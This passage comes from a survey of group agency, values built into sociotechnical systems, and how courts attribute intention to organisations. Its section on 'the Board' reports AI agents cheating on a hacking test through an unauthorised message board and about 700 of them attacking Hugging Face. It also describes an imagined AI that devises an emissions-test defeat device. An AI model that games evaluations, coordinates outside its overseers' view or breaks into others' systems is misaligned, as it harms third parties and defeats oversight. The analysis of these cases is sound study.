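Spiegel thinks that no new agent appears at any point in this story. Her alternative starts from Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. About two million years ago, a change in their environment forced early humans to hunt together or starve, and they developed the ability to form a common goal with a partner. Chimpanzees, by contrast, surround a monkey in what looks like a joint hunt, but once they have caught it each tries to take it all, which suggests that each was hunting for itself. About 150,000 years ago, as human groups became too large for everyone to know everyone else, people came to rely on shared conventions instead of personal agreement. In Spiegel's view, group behaviour consists of individuals synchronising their intentions in these ways. The only thing they must all agree on is that they want to belong to the group.

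She grants that it is often simpler to describe a company as one agent, but denies that a convenient level of description is a further level of existence. The laws of thermodynamics are likewise simpler than the statistical mechanics of particles to which they reduce. List and Pettit can accept this comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, because a gas really has a temperature even though that temperature consists entirely in the motion of its molecules. They too reject any mysterious group force, and hold that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute.

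Spiegel objects more specifically to the use of the theorem. When individual judgments cannot be combined consistently, she would say that the members have failed to form a common judgment, or that they should relax the conditions until they can. She sees no reason to bring in a group "mind of its own". But the premise-based procedure is one way of relaxing the conditions, so the two sides agree about the mathematics. They disagree about whether the boiler decision belongs to the group or to its members. Spiegel attributes it to the individuals, who have openly or tacitly agreed to accept whatever the procedure produces. This is plausible for the two officers, but the software model has not agreed to anything and has no wish to belong to the council, so she would presumably have to treat it as a tool that the officers agreed to consult. That account is harder to defend if the council replaces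 the officers with software too.

List and Pettit also compare groups with brains. We cannot in practice predict what a person will do from her neurons, which justifies talking about her beliefs. They think the difficulty of predicting a group from its members likewise justifies talking about the group's beliefs. Spiegel answers that we have independent reasons to think people have minds, but none to think groups do. She is right that the comparison proves little by itself. The case for real group agents has to rest on the indispensability argument, supported by the theorem, which rules out the easiest way of translating talk about groups into talk about members.

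Kirk Ludwig offers a more careful translation in two books on collective action, from 2016 and 2017, arguing that sentences about what groups do require no agents except individuals. "The neighbours carried the piano upstairs" is true if each neighbour, and nobody else, took part in a single carrying of the piano. Institutions are harder to explain this way, because a court can announce its ruling through a clerk, and most of a company's employees have no part in any given contract. Ludwig explains these cases by roles that people accept. They treat what the clerk reads out as the court's announcement, much as chess players treat a certain piece of wood as a king. On this account, the boiler decision requires only that the officers and their employers accept a procedure whose result counts as the council's. It doesn't require anyone to want the result or the council to believe anything.

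This accounts well for the boiler case, and it shows that a decision no member supports does not by itself prove that a group agent exists. List and Pettit's reply concerns behaviour over longer periods. They argue that groups show "patterns of collective behavior that will be lost on us" if we look only at individuals. Suppose that over five years the council replaces both officers and the software, yet continues to approve the same kinds of claims, corrects decisions that depart from its policy, and finds a new supplier when the old one closes. Someone who knew only what the original officers intended could not have predicted this. Ludwig can respond that the roles and rules persisted. He and List would then give an investigator much the same advice, to study the roles and rules, but they would disagree about whether a structure that keeps track of the facts and corrects its course deserves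 to be called an agent.

Pettit's answer to that question is that groups can make promises. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* argues that in practice only a group's dealings with others, directly or indirectly, can establish that it is an agent. The groups we recognise as agents can all enter into contracts and commitments, so they are not mere "fronts for individual agents". If the council promises a boiler and every officer then resigns, the applicant still has a claim on the council, not on the officers. For the promise to be worth anything, the council must reliably remember it, treat it as a reason to act, and find the money, even if a sceptic calls this a useful legal fiction. List's conditions require much the same capacities.

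### Artificial intelligence on social hardware

The council could replace the clerk who counts the votes with a spreadsheet, then replace the two officers, one at a time, with a second and third model, and still sort applications in the same way. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. If they are right, and the council believed at the start that an applicant qualified, it can still believe this when no people are left in the procedure.

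List reverses this idea and describes group agents as special cases of artificial intelligence, whose "hardware" is social rather than electronic. He draws on Rohit Parikh, who coined the term "social software" for voting systems, procedures and institutions that work like computer programs. Firms and AI systems both combine information from different sources, have to keep their judgments consistent overall, and revise them when new information arrives. List expects the distinction between social and electronic hardware to blur as people build more technology into social systems. The boiler council, with its two officers and one model, already combines the two.

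The comparison can hide the fact that members of a group often care about the outcome, whereas the parts of a computer have no interest in what it computes. The first officer, who thinks that the applicant lives elsewhere, can foresee that the council will approve the claim if she votes honestly. By also voting "no" on the income condition, she can defeat that condition by two votes to one, and the council will reject the claim. The software model will not do this unless something in its design or training leads it to. So two councils with identical rules can behave differently depending on whether their members care about the outcome.

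List also points out that a group's attitudes supervene on those of its members, which is why it takes an argument such as the theorem to show that one cannot simply infer the group's attitudes from theirs. An AI system's attitudes, if it has any, do not supervene on those of its designers. The designers influence the system causally, as parents influence a child, but they are not parts of it. If a company runs partly on AI agents, its attitudes may depend both on the people who are part of it and on parts that people only built.

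In October 2026 List told Franklin and Rachman that group agents are arguably the first artificial agents humans had, and named the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest that still exist. He thought that what people have learned about corporations provides a template for AI, though he did not suggest that all of it carries over. Franklin, who works on the safety of AI agents at Google DeepMind, asked whether that year's incidents with groups of AI agents were early signs of group agency. List called the incidents frightening for society and fascinating to study, then discussed what groups gain by pooling their members' answers.

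In a study from the 1990s, Nicholas Miller invented a student who always gave the class's most common answer on a multiple-choice exam. The invented student did much better than the real students on average. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If each member of a group is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Swarms of AI agents may benefit less, since instances of the same model are likely to share many errors.

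Pooling can make a group much more capable without giving it a goal. Miller's hypothetical student would get into a good university but does not want to. The same distinction applies to the much larger collectives that some researchers expect. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) informally describe artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. One of their four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence is through large collectives of AI agents. They calculate that if effective computing power grew for another ten years as it has over the past decade, each AI instance that can run today could be replaced by more instances than there are people. Their comparison with human organisations concerns what such a collective could do. Its scores on difficult tasks would not show whether it would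 pursue goals of its own.

### Treating AI instances as an organisation

When many instances of a model are running, it is unclear what counts as one AI. People use "AI" for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), for one running instance with its tools, and for a persona that several models share. In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) argues that we cannot determine from any of these what an AI's values are, how much power it has, or who would be bound by a deal with it. He suggests treating groups of instances that take coordinated action in the world as "AI organisations", and applying what we know about human organisations to them.

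This is a good way to decide which instances to examine together. It groups ten instances of three different models that divide up a project, but not a million copies of one model answering unrelated questions. But Variengien's human comparisons range from freelancers to social movements and nation-states, and List would not count all of these as group agents. A social movement, for example, may be closer to a strike than to a union. Calling a set of instances an organisation therefore leaves open whether it has goals beyond those of its members.

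Variengien also expects the form of such organisations to depend on what the instances regard as themselves. An instance that identifies with every copy of its weights has more reason to help the other copies than one concerned only with its own run. The aggregation argument, too, depends on how much the members differ. Three judges who agree about every condition can never produce the boiler result, and an investigator could learn the council's verdict by asking any one of them. If all the instances in a swarm reason alike from the same information, looking for the swarm's attitudes in its members may work well. This method becomes unreliable when the instances have different information, tasks or roles.

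### The AI agents' shared board

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had different roles and left detailed records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the main facts. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, each in its own closed-off computing environment. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them helped one another cheat through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined it.

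The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the message board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its computing budget was running low. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, draws on METR's study to describe how the agents developed conventions for claiming shared resources, delegating tasks, and pausing or vetoing an operation, which remained in use as individual agents came and went. He calls the resulting social entity "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board where it formed.

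Some agents came to treat the collective as an authority. One promised to join an experiment that might end its own run but would produce information for others, and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". It then asked for a delay, but decided to go ahead when another agent reminded it of its commitment. Grinbaum calls this loop "self-transcendence", in which agents jointly create rules that each of them then faces as if the rules came from outside. He warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal the real causes of its behaviour. It is also unclear how typical the published exchanges are, since investigators had AI systems do much of the selecting.

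List's conditions give a mixed result. The stored files represented a good deal about the test and outlasted the agents that wrote them, but library books also represent a good deal and outlast their writers, without being the library's beliefs. For the files to contain the Board's beliefs, something would have to determine what the Board accepts when two files conflict, and Grinbaum finds that the Board had no unified procedure for forming decisions.

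The evidence for goals is also ambiguous. The agents had all received the same kind of task, so saying that the Board wanted to beat the test may mean only that each agent wanted to, as with strikers who all want higher pay. The agent that risked its run is better evidence, because it put the collective's needs ahead of finishing its own task. But this shows only that one agent believed the collective had needs, and such beliefs can be mistaken, as when people have obeyed secret societies that existed only on paper.

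The agents had the capacity to act on their surroundings, and they used it for days. Their internal organisation included part of what French looked for, since it had recognised positions and a veto, which is a rule about who may stop what. But no rule made the attack a decision of the whole group, and about 500 users of the board took no part in it. No single leader decided for the rest either. The most visible coordinator assigned many tasks, but METR found that it was not the main coordinator of the attack.

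Grinbaum describes the Board as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". That seems right, and his idea of self-transcendence is not a reason to attribute more agency to the Board. As he notes, queues and markets also constrain the people who produce them. A queue at a bus stop makes newcomers stand at the back without having any desires.

The records also suit Spiegel's approach unusually well. She thinks AI-assisted research could in principle make it increasingly possible to describe collective behaviour in terms of individuals, and METR's investigators used AI systems to work through about 1,300 long transcripts. Grinbaum objects that an agent's original task never fully explains what it did, because one also needs to know what other agents had promised, assigned and agreed. But an individualist can include these facts in the explanation, since the other agents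 are individuals too. To show that a goal belonged to the Board, researchers would need evidence that it stayed the same when the agents holding it changed, which requires causal tests as well as records.

Pettit's (2023) account gives a clearer verdict. It distinguishes five elements of group agency: pursuing purposes flexibly, members going along with this, authorising a voice to speak for the group, constructing that voice, and being able to make commitments. The agents were flexible, many of them went along with what the collective seemed to require, and they held one another to promises. But these promises were between agents, and Grinbaum describes no voice that could commit the whole group. If Hugging Face had tried to negotiate an end to the attack, it might have reached a coordinator who could call off one project, but no agent whose commitments the other 699 had agreed to honour.

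## Values and purposes put in by designers and users

Nobody designed the Board, but most sociotechnical systems contain machines and rules that somebody designed. An investigator can therefore ask what the people who commissioned, built and ran a system wanted from it. The investigator is looking for values that people have built into the system, as a town builds its concern for safety into a sea dike, so this method does not require the system to have a mind.

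### Intended, embodied and realised values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel sorts the values connected with a system into three groups:

- Intended values are those the designers want the system to serve.
- Embodied values are those the designers wanted and the system does serve, provided that people use it properly.
- Realised values are those the system serves in actual operation.

Van de Poel thinks only embodied values belong to the system itself. Good intentions belong to the designers, and they may produce a useless machine. Actual results can also mislead, since one crash caused by misuse or a freak event doesn't make a self-driving car unsafe.

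On his account, a thing embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and it does so because of their design. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to stop floods and the design works. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, whatever its makers hoped, because it fails to help the patient. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing because nobody designed it for that.

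People rarely design a whole sociotechnical system at once, so van de Poel relaxes the conditions for systems. He counts a system as embodying a value if the components people designed for that value make the system serve it. Proper use means that people follow the system's rules and its software runs as specified. The people in the system don't need to hold the value themselves.

Suppose that, after complaints, the delivery company decides Hillside should get the same service as other districts. Its engineers make the software offer every Hillside order to the nearest courier within a minute. Couriers still refuse these orders, as the rules allow, because late deliveries still cost them their bonus. Equal service is now an intended value, but the system does not embody it, since Hillside can go without meals even if everyone follows the rules.

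The company then forbids couriers to refuse Hillside orders and stops counting late deliveries there against the bonus. The system now embodies equal service, because meals will arrive if people follow the rules. But some couriers report a flat tyre whenever a Hillside order comes up, and nobody checks. Few meals arrive, so the system does not achieve equal service even though it embodies it. To fix this, the company only has to enforce its rules, whereas it had to change them to fix the earlier problem.

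Software that learns can also undo a value its designers built in. If the routing software learns from the failed deliveries to quote Hillside customers a two-hour wait, they will stop ordering, and the district will lose its service even if every courier becomes honest. Van de Poel would say that the software has "disembodied" the value. An investigator therefore cannot rely on the original design documents and has to re-examine such a system periodically.

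### Winner's bridges

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) uses about 200 low overpasses on Long Island, New York, to illustrate the idea that technical things can embody forms of power. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low so that twelve-foot buses could not use his parkways. This would keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

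Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the evidence for Moses's motive came from two interviews Caro conducted decades later. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other with a planner who had inferred the motive after measuring a bridge with a yardstick. Joerges added that American parkways excluded buses and trucks anyway, with one exception near Washington, and that other roads led to the beaches. Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, and higher bridges would have cost much more.

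Some of this evidence concerns Moses's intentions, and some concerns the bridges' effects. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a bus timetable in 1999. According to a post on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, they considered publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". The timetable is evidence of where buses ran, but not of what Moses wanted. Jones Beach did remain largely white, but the bridges may not have been the reason. Moses wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent fare was sending low-income families to Coney Island instead.

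Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing unusual is weaker. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that the historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found that Moses's were substantially lower. Buses were banned on parkways generally, so the ban cannot explain this difference. The measurements fit Shapiro's account, but they don't establish a motive, since Moses might have been saving money or fitting the bridges to the landscape. The bridges may also have made the ban harder to reverse, because rebuilding 200 overpasses is harder than repealing a rule.

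Winner gives a second example, so his argument does not depend on Moses. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers could run them, but they made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he abandoned them after three years. By then he had destroyed his skilled moulders' union. His stated aim, to "weed out the bad element among the men", is better evidence that he intended this than the poor castings, which alone prove little because the machines were largely untested and he could have misjudged them.

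Winner also argued that technology can favour some people over others without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed decades of agricultural research that had tended to favour large businesses.

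Joerges acknowledges this part of the argument, and his corrections to the Moses story do not affect it. But the harvester example also shows a limit of looking for values in designers' intentions. If asked what they wanted, the harvester's developers would talk about cheaper tomatoes and not about its effect on small farms.

### The Volkswagen software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and switched on equipment to reduce pollution. In ordinary driving, the software switched the equipment off, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, use this case to distinguish three kinds of agency:

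- Causal agency is the thin sense of making a difference, which the software had because it controlled the engine.
- Intentional agency is the power to act on an intention, which they attribute only to people.
- Triadic agency is the combined agency of a user who wants to achieve a goal, a designer who makes an artefact for that purpose, and the artefact.

Johnson and Verdicchio use "user" to mean whoever commissions the artefact, so the users here were Volkswagen's managers, not its drivers. The managers wanted a car that performed well and passed the test. The engineers allegedly realised that the engine could not do both without more investment, were afraid to tell their superiors, and wrote the software instead. All three parts of the triad contributed to the fraud, but Johnson and Verdicchio hold only the people responsible. They differ here from theorists who treat people and things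 symmetrically.

If the managers' version is true, they intended to sell lawful cars while the engineers intended to cheat. In van de Poel's terms, compliance with the law was one of the managers' intended values, but the cars embodied deception instead, because the engineers had designed them to deceive. Asking what Volkswagen as a whole intended would hide this difference between the two groups, whereas the triad directs attention to what each group asked for and knew. The managers may be partly responsible even if they never ordered anyone to cheat, since they set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

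Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI. The managers tell it to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and it invents the same trick. Johnson and Verdicchio think an AI has no intentions, so in their view nobody in this triad intended to cheat. They would therefore investigate an earlier triad, in which the managers commissioned the AI and human engineers built it. If those people never considered that the AI might break the law, they may have been negligent. The example was futuristic in 2018, but the agents that cheated on OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 did something similar.

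Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that an AI has no intentions rests on the view that computation and mental states are different kinds of thing, and they admit that they cannot prove this. Their advice doesn't depend on that claim. Even if the AI did intend to cheat, we would still want to know what the managers had asked for and what limits they had set. Their reason for holding people responsible is the practical one that people behave better when they expect to answer for the results. But the managers' goal explains less about the design when an AI produces it. The managers wanted the car to pass the test, and either a legitimate engine or a fraudulent one would have achieved that.

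### Human goals in artificial agents

Popa argues more strongly, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that an AI system counts as an agent only in a minimal sense, and that even this sense involves human goals. A minimal agent is distinct from its surroundings and acts by itself in accordance with a goal or norm, but it needs no mental representations. In an AI system, however, the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the system. The system may set further goals, but only as steps towards the goals that people gave it.

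Popa's main example is an app that monitors its users' mental health. When the information about a user is ambiguous, the app overestimates her risk of self-harm. This design choice makes sense if the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, but the software's operations alone cannot explain it.

Suppose the app later classifies a user as recovered and stops advising her, and she falls ill again. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because no human has enough control over the machines' actions to be responsible for the harm. Popa replies that the gap appears only if we look at the machine's operations and ignore its purpose. If the app's purpose was to monitor the user's health, classifying her as recovered was a failure. Responsibility may lie with the designers and with the medical professionals who thought the app suitable for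 her.

Popa is right that we cannot call the app's conclusion an error without knowing the app's purpose. But knowing the purpose only helps us judge what the app does, not predict it. Nobody could have worked out from the goal of improving mental health that the app would prematurely declare this user well.

It is also less clear than Popa suggests that a goal must belong to whoever first set it. People acquire many goals from their parents and teachers, and those goals become their own. List's comparison of designers with parents suggests that something similar could happen with AI. Popa could reply that people, unlike today's AI systems, can set new goals that do not serve the old ones. But that would be a difference in what people and AI systems can do now, and it would not follow merely from people having designed the AI.

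### Values that arise in use

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, deny that designers can put values into AI. They define a value as something that people consider important, and stress that the meaning of a value changes over time. For example, respect for persons was not connected with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to obtain informed consent before experimenting on patients. Johnson and Verdicchio favour the idea of co-production, in which technology and society shape each other. People's values influence what they build, which in turn changes how they understand those values.

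One of their examples is an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who studied how a social network distributed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. Fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned each chance to show an advertisement, and companies selling consumer products bid heavily to reach young women, which made it more expensive to show them the job advertisement. The result came from the combination of the code, the auction and the other advertisers' bids, although the code contained no preference for men. People call the result biased because they care who hears about these jobs.

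Johnson and Verdicchio also challenge van de Poel with the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system, which its designers intended to protect Israeli lives. They ask what happens to this value if Hamas finds a way to get missiles through. The code would be the same as before, so it is hard to see how it could have lost the value.

Van de Poel can answer that the system still embodies the value if it protects people in normal circumstances, even though a particular attack stops it from realising the value. But somebody has to decide which circumstances are normal, and if the new kind of attack becomes routine, the same code may no longer protect anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio are therefore right that the code alone does not determine which values a system embodies. They are less fair in suggesting that van de Poel may locate values in the code, because his account also covers rules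 and people's roles. Kudina and van de Poel's view that practices change values is close to co-production.

Designers' choices still matter on either view. The social network could hold a separate auction for job advertisements, so that they no longer competed with cosmetics advertisements. If more women then saw the job advertisements, while the users and advertisers stayed the same, the new rule would explain the difference. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can help, provided it involves more than the code.

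### Results that nobody intended

The job advertisements and the original withdrawal from Hillside are difficult for any method that starts from people's intentions. Van de Poel discusses a similar case, a recommender system that regularly draws its users into echo chambers although its designers only wanted to serve them. He concludes that the system does not embody untruth, because nobody designed it for that. But once the designers see that the harm recurs, they have a duty to redesign the system, and one can say that it fails to embody the opposite value, truth.

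This conclusion is too coarse for assessing what a system tends to do. On Van de Poel's account, a delivery platform that serves every district equally, although nobody planned it, fails to embody equal service, just like the one that stopped serving Hillside.

He keeps the requirement of intention because he thinks that a bread knife would otherwise embody killing. But we can also exclude the knife because killing is not its proper use. People end up in echo chambers, by contrast, when they use the recommender exactly as its designers meant them to. We could count whatever regularly follows from proper use as a feature of the system, and ask separately whether anyone intended it. This would matter most for systems that learn, which van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* are more prone to unintended results than traditional sociotechnical systems.

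People's purposes become relevant again once somebody notices the result. Suppose the delivery company's managers discover that the software keeps couriers out of Hillside and leave it alone because the district is expensive to serve. They have given the software a new purpose, and van de Poel allows that people can redesign a thing in this way without physically changing it. If the managers merely neglect the problem, they are more like Anscombe's man at the pump, who knows the effect of his work but does not aim at it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know when the managers learned of the withdrawal and why they left the rules as they were.

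## How courts find intention in an organisation's systems

Suppose the residents of Hillside sue the delivery company, claiming it deliberately cut them off. The court would have to decide what the company intended, because many legal rules depend on the defendant's state of mind. A false statement is deceit only if whoever made it knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and a deliberate wrong usually brings a heavier penalty than a careless one. Courts apply most of these rules to companies as well as to people. Traditionally, they look for a person whose mind can count as the company's.

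### The directing mind

English courts have used the identification theory since 1915. It holds that a company knows or intends something only if somebody who represents its "directing mind and will" does, which usually means the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers. The Australian law professor Elise Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience*, quotes James Gobert's complaint that the theory "works best in cases where it is needed least". She argues that it works reasonably well for small firms with a simple structure and badly for large ones, where middle managers make many of the decisions and several departments may each hold part of the relevant knowledge.

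One of her examples is the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated from figures that banks submitted. A defendant in the Barclays case testified that traders routinely asked the submitters for a rate that suited them, that the practice was widespread on the trading floor, and that he had learnt it from his mentors. Prosecutors put individuals on trial but concluded that they could not prosecute Barclays, because they lacked evidence against anyone senior enough to be its directing mind.

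The theory also favours organisations whose boards are uninformed, since a board cannot intend what it never hears about. Automation makes the problem worse because there may be no employee who decides on a particular harmful act.

Some courts have tried adding up what different employees know. If one clerk at an insurer knows that a customer has died and another knows that the insurer is still collecting his premiums, this approach treats the insurer as knowing both facts, even if nobody there has put them together. Judges have criticised the approach as unprincipled, and it doesn't help when no employee is involved.

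### Reading a state of mind off a system

Under Bant's alternative, Systems Intentionality, a company manifests its state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. A system is an organised set of steps, and a policy is a more general principle about what the company values and how it intends to operate. A practice is a habit that often develops informally and that staff pass on to newcomers. Courts should look at what the company does, even if its handbook describes something else.

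She explains the idea with a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe shows that they intend to bake and to end up with a cake, and that they know what flour is and how to beat an egg. We can tell all this without reading their mind, even if a food processor does the mixing. Companies have no natural memory and their staff come and go, so they depend on systems like recipes even more than cooks do.

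When a company adopts and runs a system, it shows a general intention to engage in the conduct the system involves, because people seldom carry out a coordinated series of steps by accident. The system shows a specific intention to bring about a result only if it is apt to produce that result and always or usually does. In a 2005 Australian case, a company called National Exchange wrote to another company's shareholders offering to buy their shares for much less than they were worth. The second page of the offer disclosed a correct range of values, but 257 shareholders accepted anyway. The court found that National Exchange had set out systematically to exploit inexperienced people. Bant points out that the scheme could make money only if some of the shareholders were inexperienced, so the company must have known that some were, even if it knew nothing about any individual shareholder.

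On Bant's account, a company knows whatever it needs to know for its system to work. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian financial group AMP charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice, using software that deducted the fees automatically. Because AMP sold life insurance, it knew that customers die, and therefore that some deductions would become unlawful unless somebody stopped them. Yet it had no working process for stopping them. Bant treats the missing check as part of the system, just as leaving out eggs can be part of a recipe.

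A company that pleads mistake has to show that its system failed to run as it was supposed to. A cook who produces pancakes from a cake recipe once may have made a mistake, but if she keeps producing them and starts selling them, she means to make pancakes. Some errors are real, however. Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, cites a 2022 judgment accepting that a coding error had led AMP's financial planning company to charge fees for no service. The judge still counted the company's failure to notice and correct the error against it.

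### The college that removed its safeguards

The model reached Australia's highest court in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses under a government loan scheme. The government paid the fees to the college, and each student owed the government the fees plus 20 per cent. The debt for each unit of study arose immediately after the unit's "census date". If an agent signed up a student who did not understand the agreement, and she was still enrolled on that date, she would owe A$6,000 for a A$5,000 unit even if she never began it.

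The college had two safeguards against this. Its staff phoned people whom agents had signed up, to check that they were suitable and wanted the course, and it withdrew students who had shown no sign of studying before the census date. The court's summary of the two appeals, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), records that the college removed both safeguards for the enrolment period from 7 September to 18 December 2015, although it knew the risks they reduced.

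The High Court held that this system was unconscionable and so contrary to Australian consumer law. The law firm Ashurst stresses in *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* that the court reached this result without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to come to harm. The court also used the older method in this case. It held that Mr Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, had been knowingly concerned in the conduct, and then attributed his knowledge and actions to the parent.

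Two of the seven judges explicitly reasoned in terms of corporate systems. Justice Gordon cited Bant's work and wrote that one can understand a corporate system "as a manifestation of corporate intentionality" (quoted by the law firm Macpherson Kelley). Justice Edelman wrote separately and preferred the name "systems liability". Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, says Justices Steward and Beech-Jones arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis too, which would make a majority of four.

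It is unclear how far this reasoning extends, because the statute, unlike most fraud laws, expressly applies to a "system of conduct". Bant argues that neither Gordon nor Edelman confined the approach to that statute, but she accepts that much depends on how later judges read the case.

### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2020 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. No court has found what the government as a whole intended by it. Bant asks what courts would find if they applied her model to the Commonwealth of Australia, which is a legal person like a company.

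Under Australian law, welfare payments depend on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Robodebt instead used the person's annual income divided by 26. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, so Robodebt would count this as A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned.

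| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$100 |

She received exactly what she was entitled to, but averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid by A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$6,500 in total. The average understates her income for the months she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so that error doesn't cancel the other. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but as Bant observes, many people are on welfare because their income is not stable.

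She concludes that the Commonwealth knew the scheme would produce false debts. This was obvious from its basic features, which were automatic demands, averaging, and a target group that included many people with irregular earnings. Before Robodebt, the welfare agency had used averaging largely as a first step, after which staff looked into the person's real income, but Robodebt removed that check.

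To identify the purpose, Bant looks at the rest of the scheme. Recipients had to disprove their debts online, often with years-old wage records that nobody had required them to keep. The government penalised people who failed to respond, including those who had moved after leaving welfare and had no duty to report their new address. It took money without first going to court, and it removed a six-year limit on recovering old debts. It defended cases before the appeals tribunal but never appealed when it lost. Only decisions on further appeal were published, so other recipients could not learn that people were winning. Bant argues that all this made sense as a way to raise revenue, which would work only if many people could not successfully dispute false debts, and she calls that purpose predatory.

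Officials first said that Robodebt protected the integrity of the welfare system, and when complaints mounted they spoke of administrative errors. Ministers later told a royal commission that their departments had not fully briefed them, and some senior public servants said they had not understood the scheme. In the recipients' class action, Justice Murphy called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration", but he distinguished proving that ministers and officials should have known that averaging was unreliable from proving that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The government settled without admitting liability. Bant considers the officials' personal ignorance irrelevant, because the Commonwealth can know what its own scheme does even if each minister is telling the truth. She also rejects the explanation of administrative error, since the core of the scheme ran as designed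 and unchanged until it ended.

Bant's case is stronger on knowledge than on purpose. Dividing by 26 is simple enough for the consequences to be obvious, and the government kept doing it for years despite complaints. That fits her definition of recklessness as unreasonably going ahead with conduct that one knows is likely to cause harm. To show a predatory purpose, Bant argues that the scheme could not accurately recover genuine overpayments, so its purpose must have been new revenue. But people often pursue a genuine aim by a bad method, and some recipients may really have been overpaid. The better evidence of a revenue motive is the royal commission's finding that ministers pressured public servants to deliver budget savings, but this is evidence about individuals, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

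### Discovering an intention or stipulating one

Bant says that courts infer a person's intention but construct a company's, by interpreting its system objectively. An inference about a person can be wrong because she has a mind apart from what she does. A cook, for example, might be following a recipe absent-mindedly or for a bet. Bant accepts that a company has no such separate mind. A court can still get the facts about the company's system wrong, but if it gets them right, there is no hidden corporate intention for its interpretation to miss.

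She calls her model realist, by which she means that a company is a responsible legal person and more than the sum of its employees. In List's terms, though, the model is closer to interpretivism. Edelman's wording is more cautious. He wrote that the law treats a company as having an intention "as though the system, as a construct, were a natural person". An article in LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, calls corporate consciousness a legal fiction.

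The law can reasonably rely on a fiction, and judges routinely hold people to what their contracts say, whatever they privately had in mind. But the fiction limits what we can learn about agency from the courts' method. The court starts from the fact that the company is a legal person and asks which mental states to assign to it. If it applied the same reasoning to a thermostat, it would find a general intention to heat the room. Bant avoids that result by attributing the intention to whoever adopts a system and denying that the system is itself an agent. On that account, nobody holds the intention if a result depends on several companies, their customers and a steep hill, and nobody adopted the whole arrangement.

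The intention a court finds also depends on where it draws the system's boundary. It will find an intention to collect fees if it looks only at AMP's deduction software, but if it includes the missing checks, it may find what Bant describes as an intention to "keep taking fees until manual intervention". She says that courts should choose a level of generality that suits the legal issue. This is sensible advice, but it means that the intention found depends partly on the issue being decided.

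### Side effects and learned software

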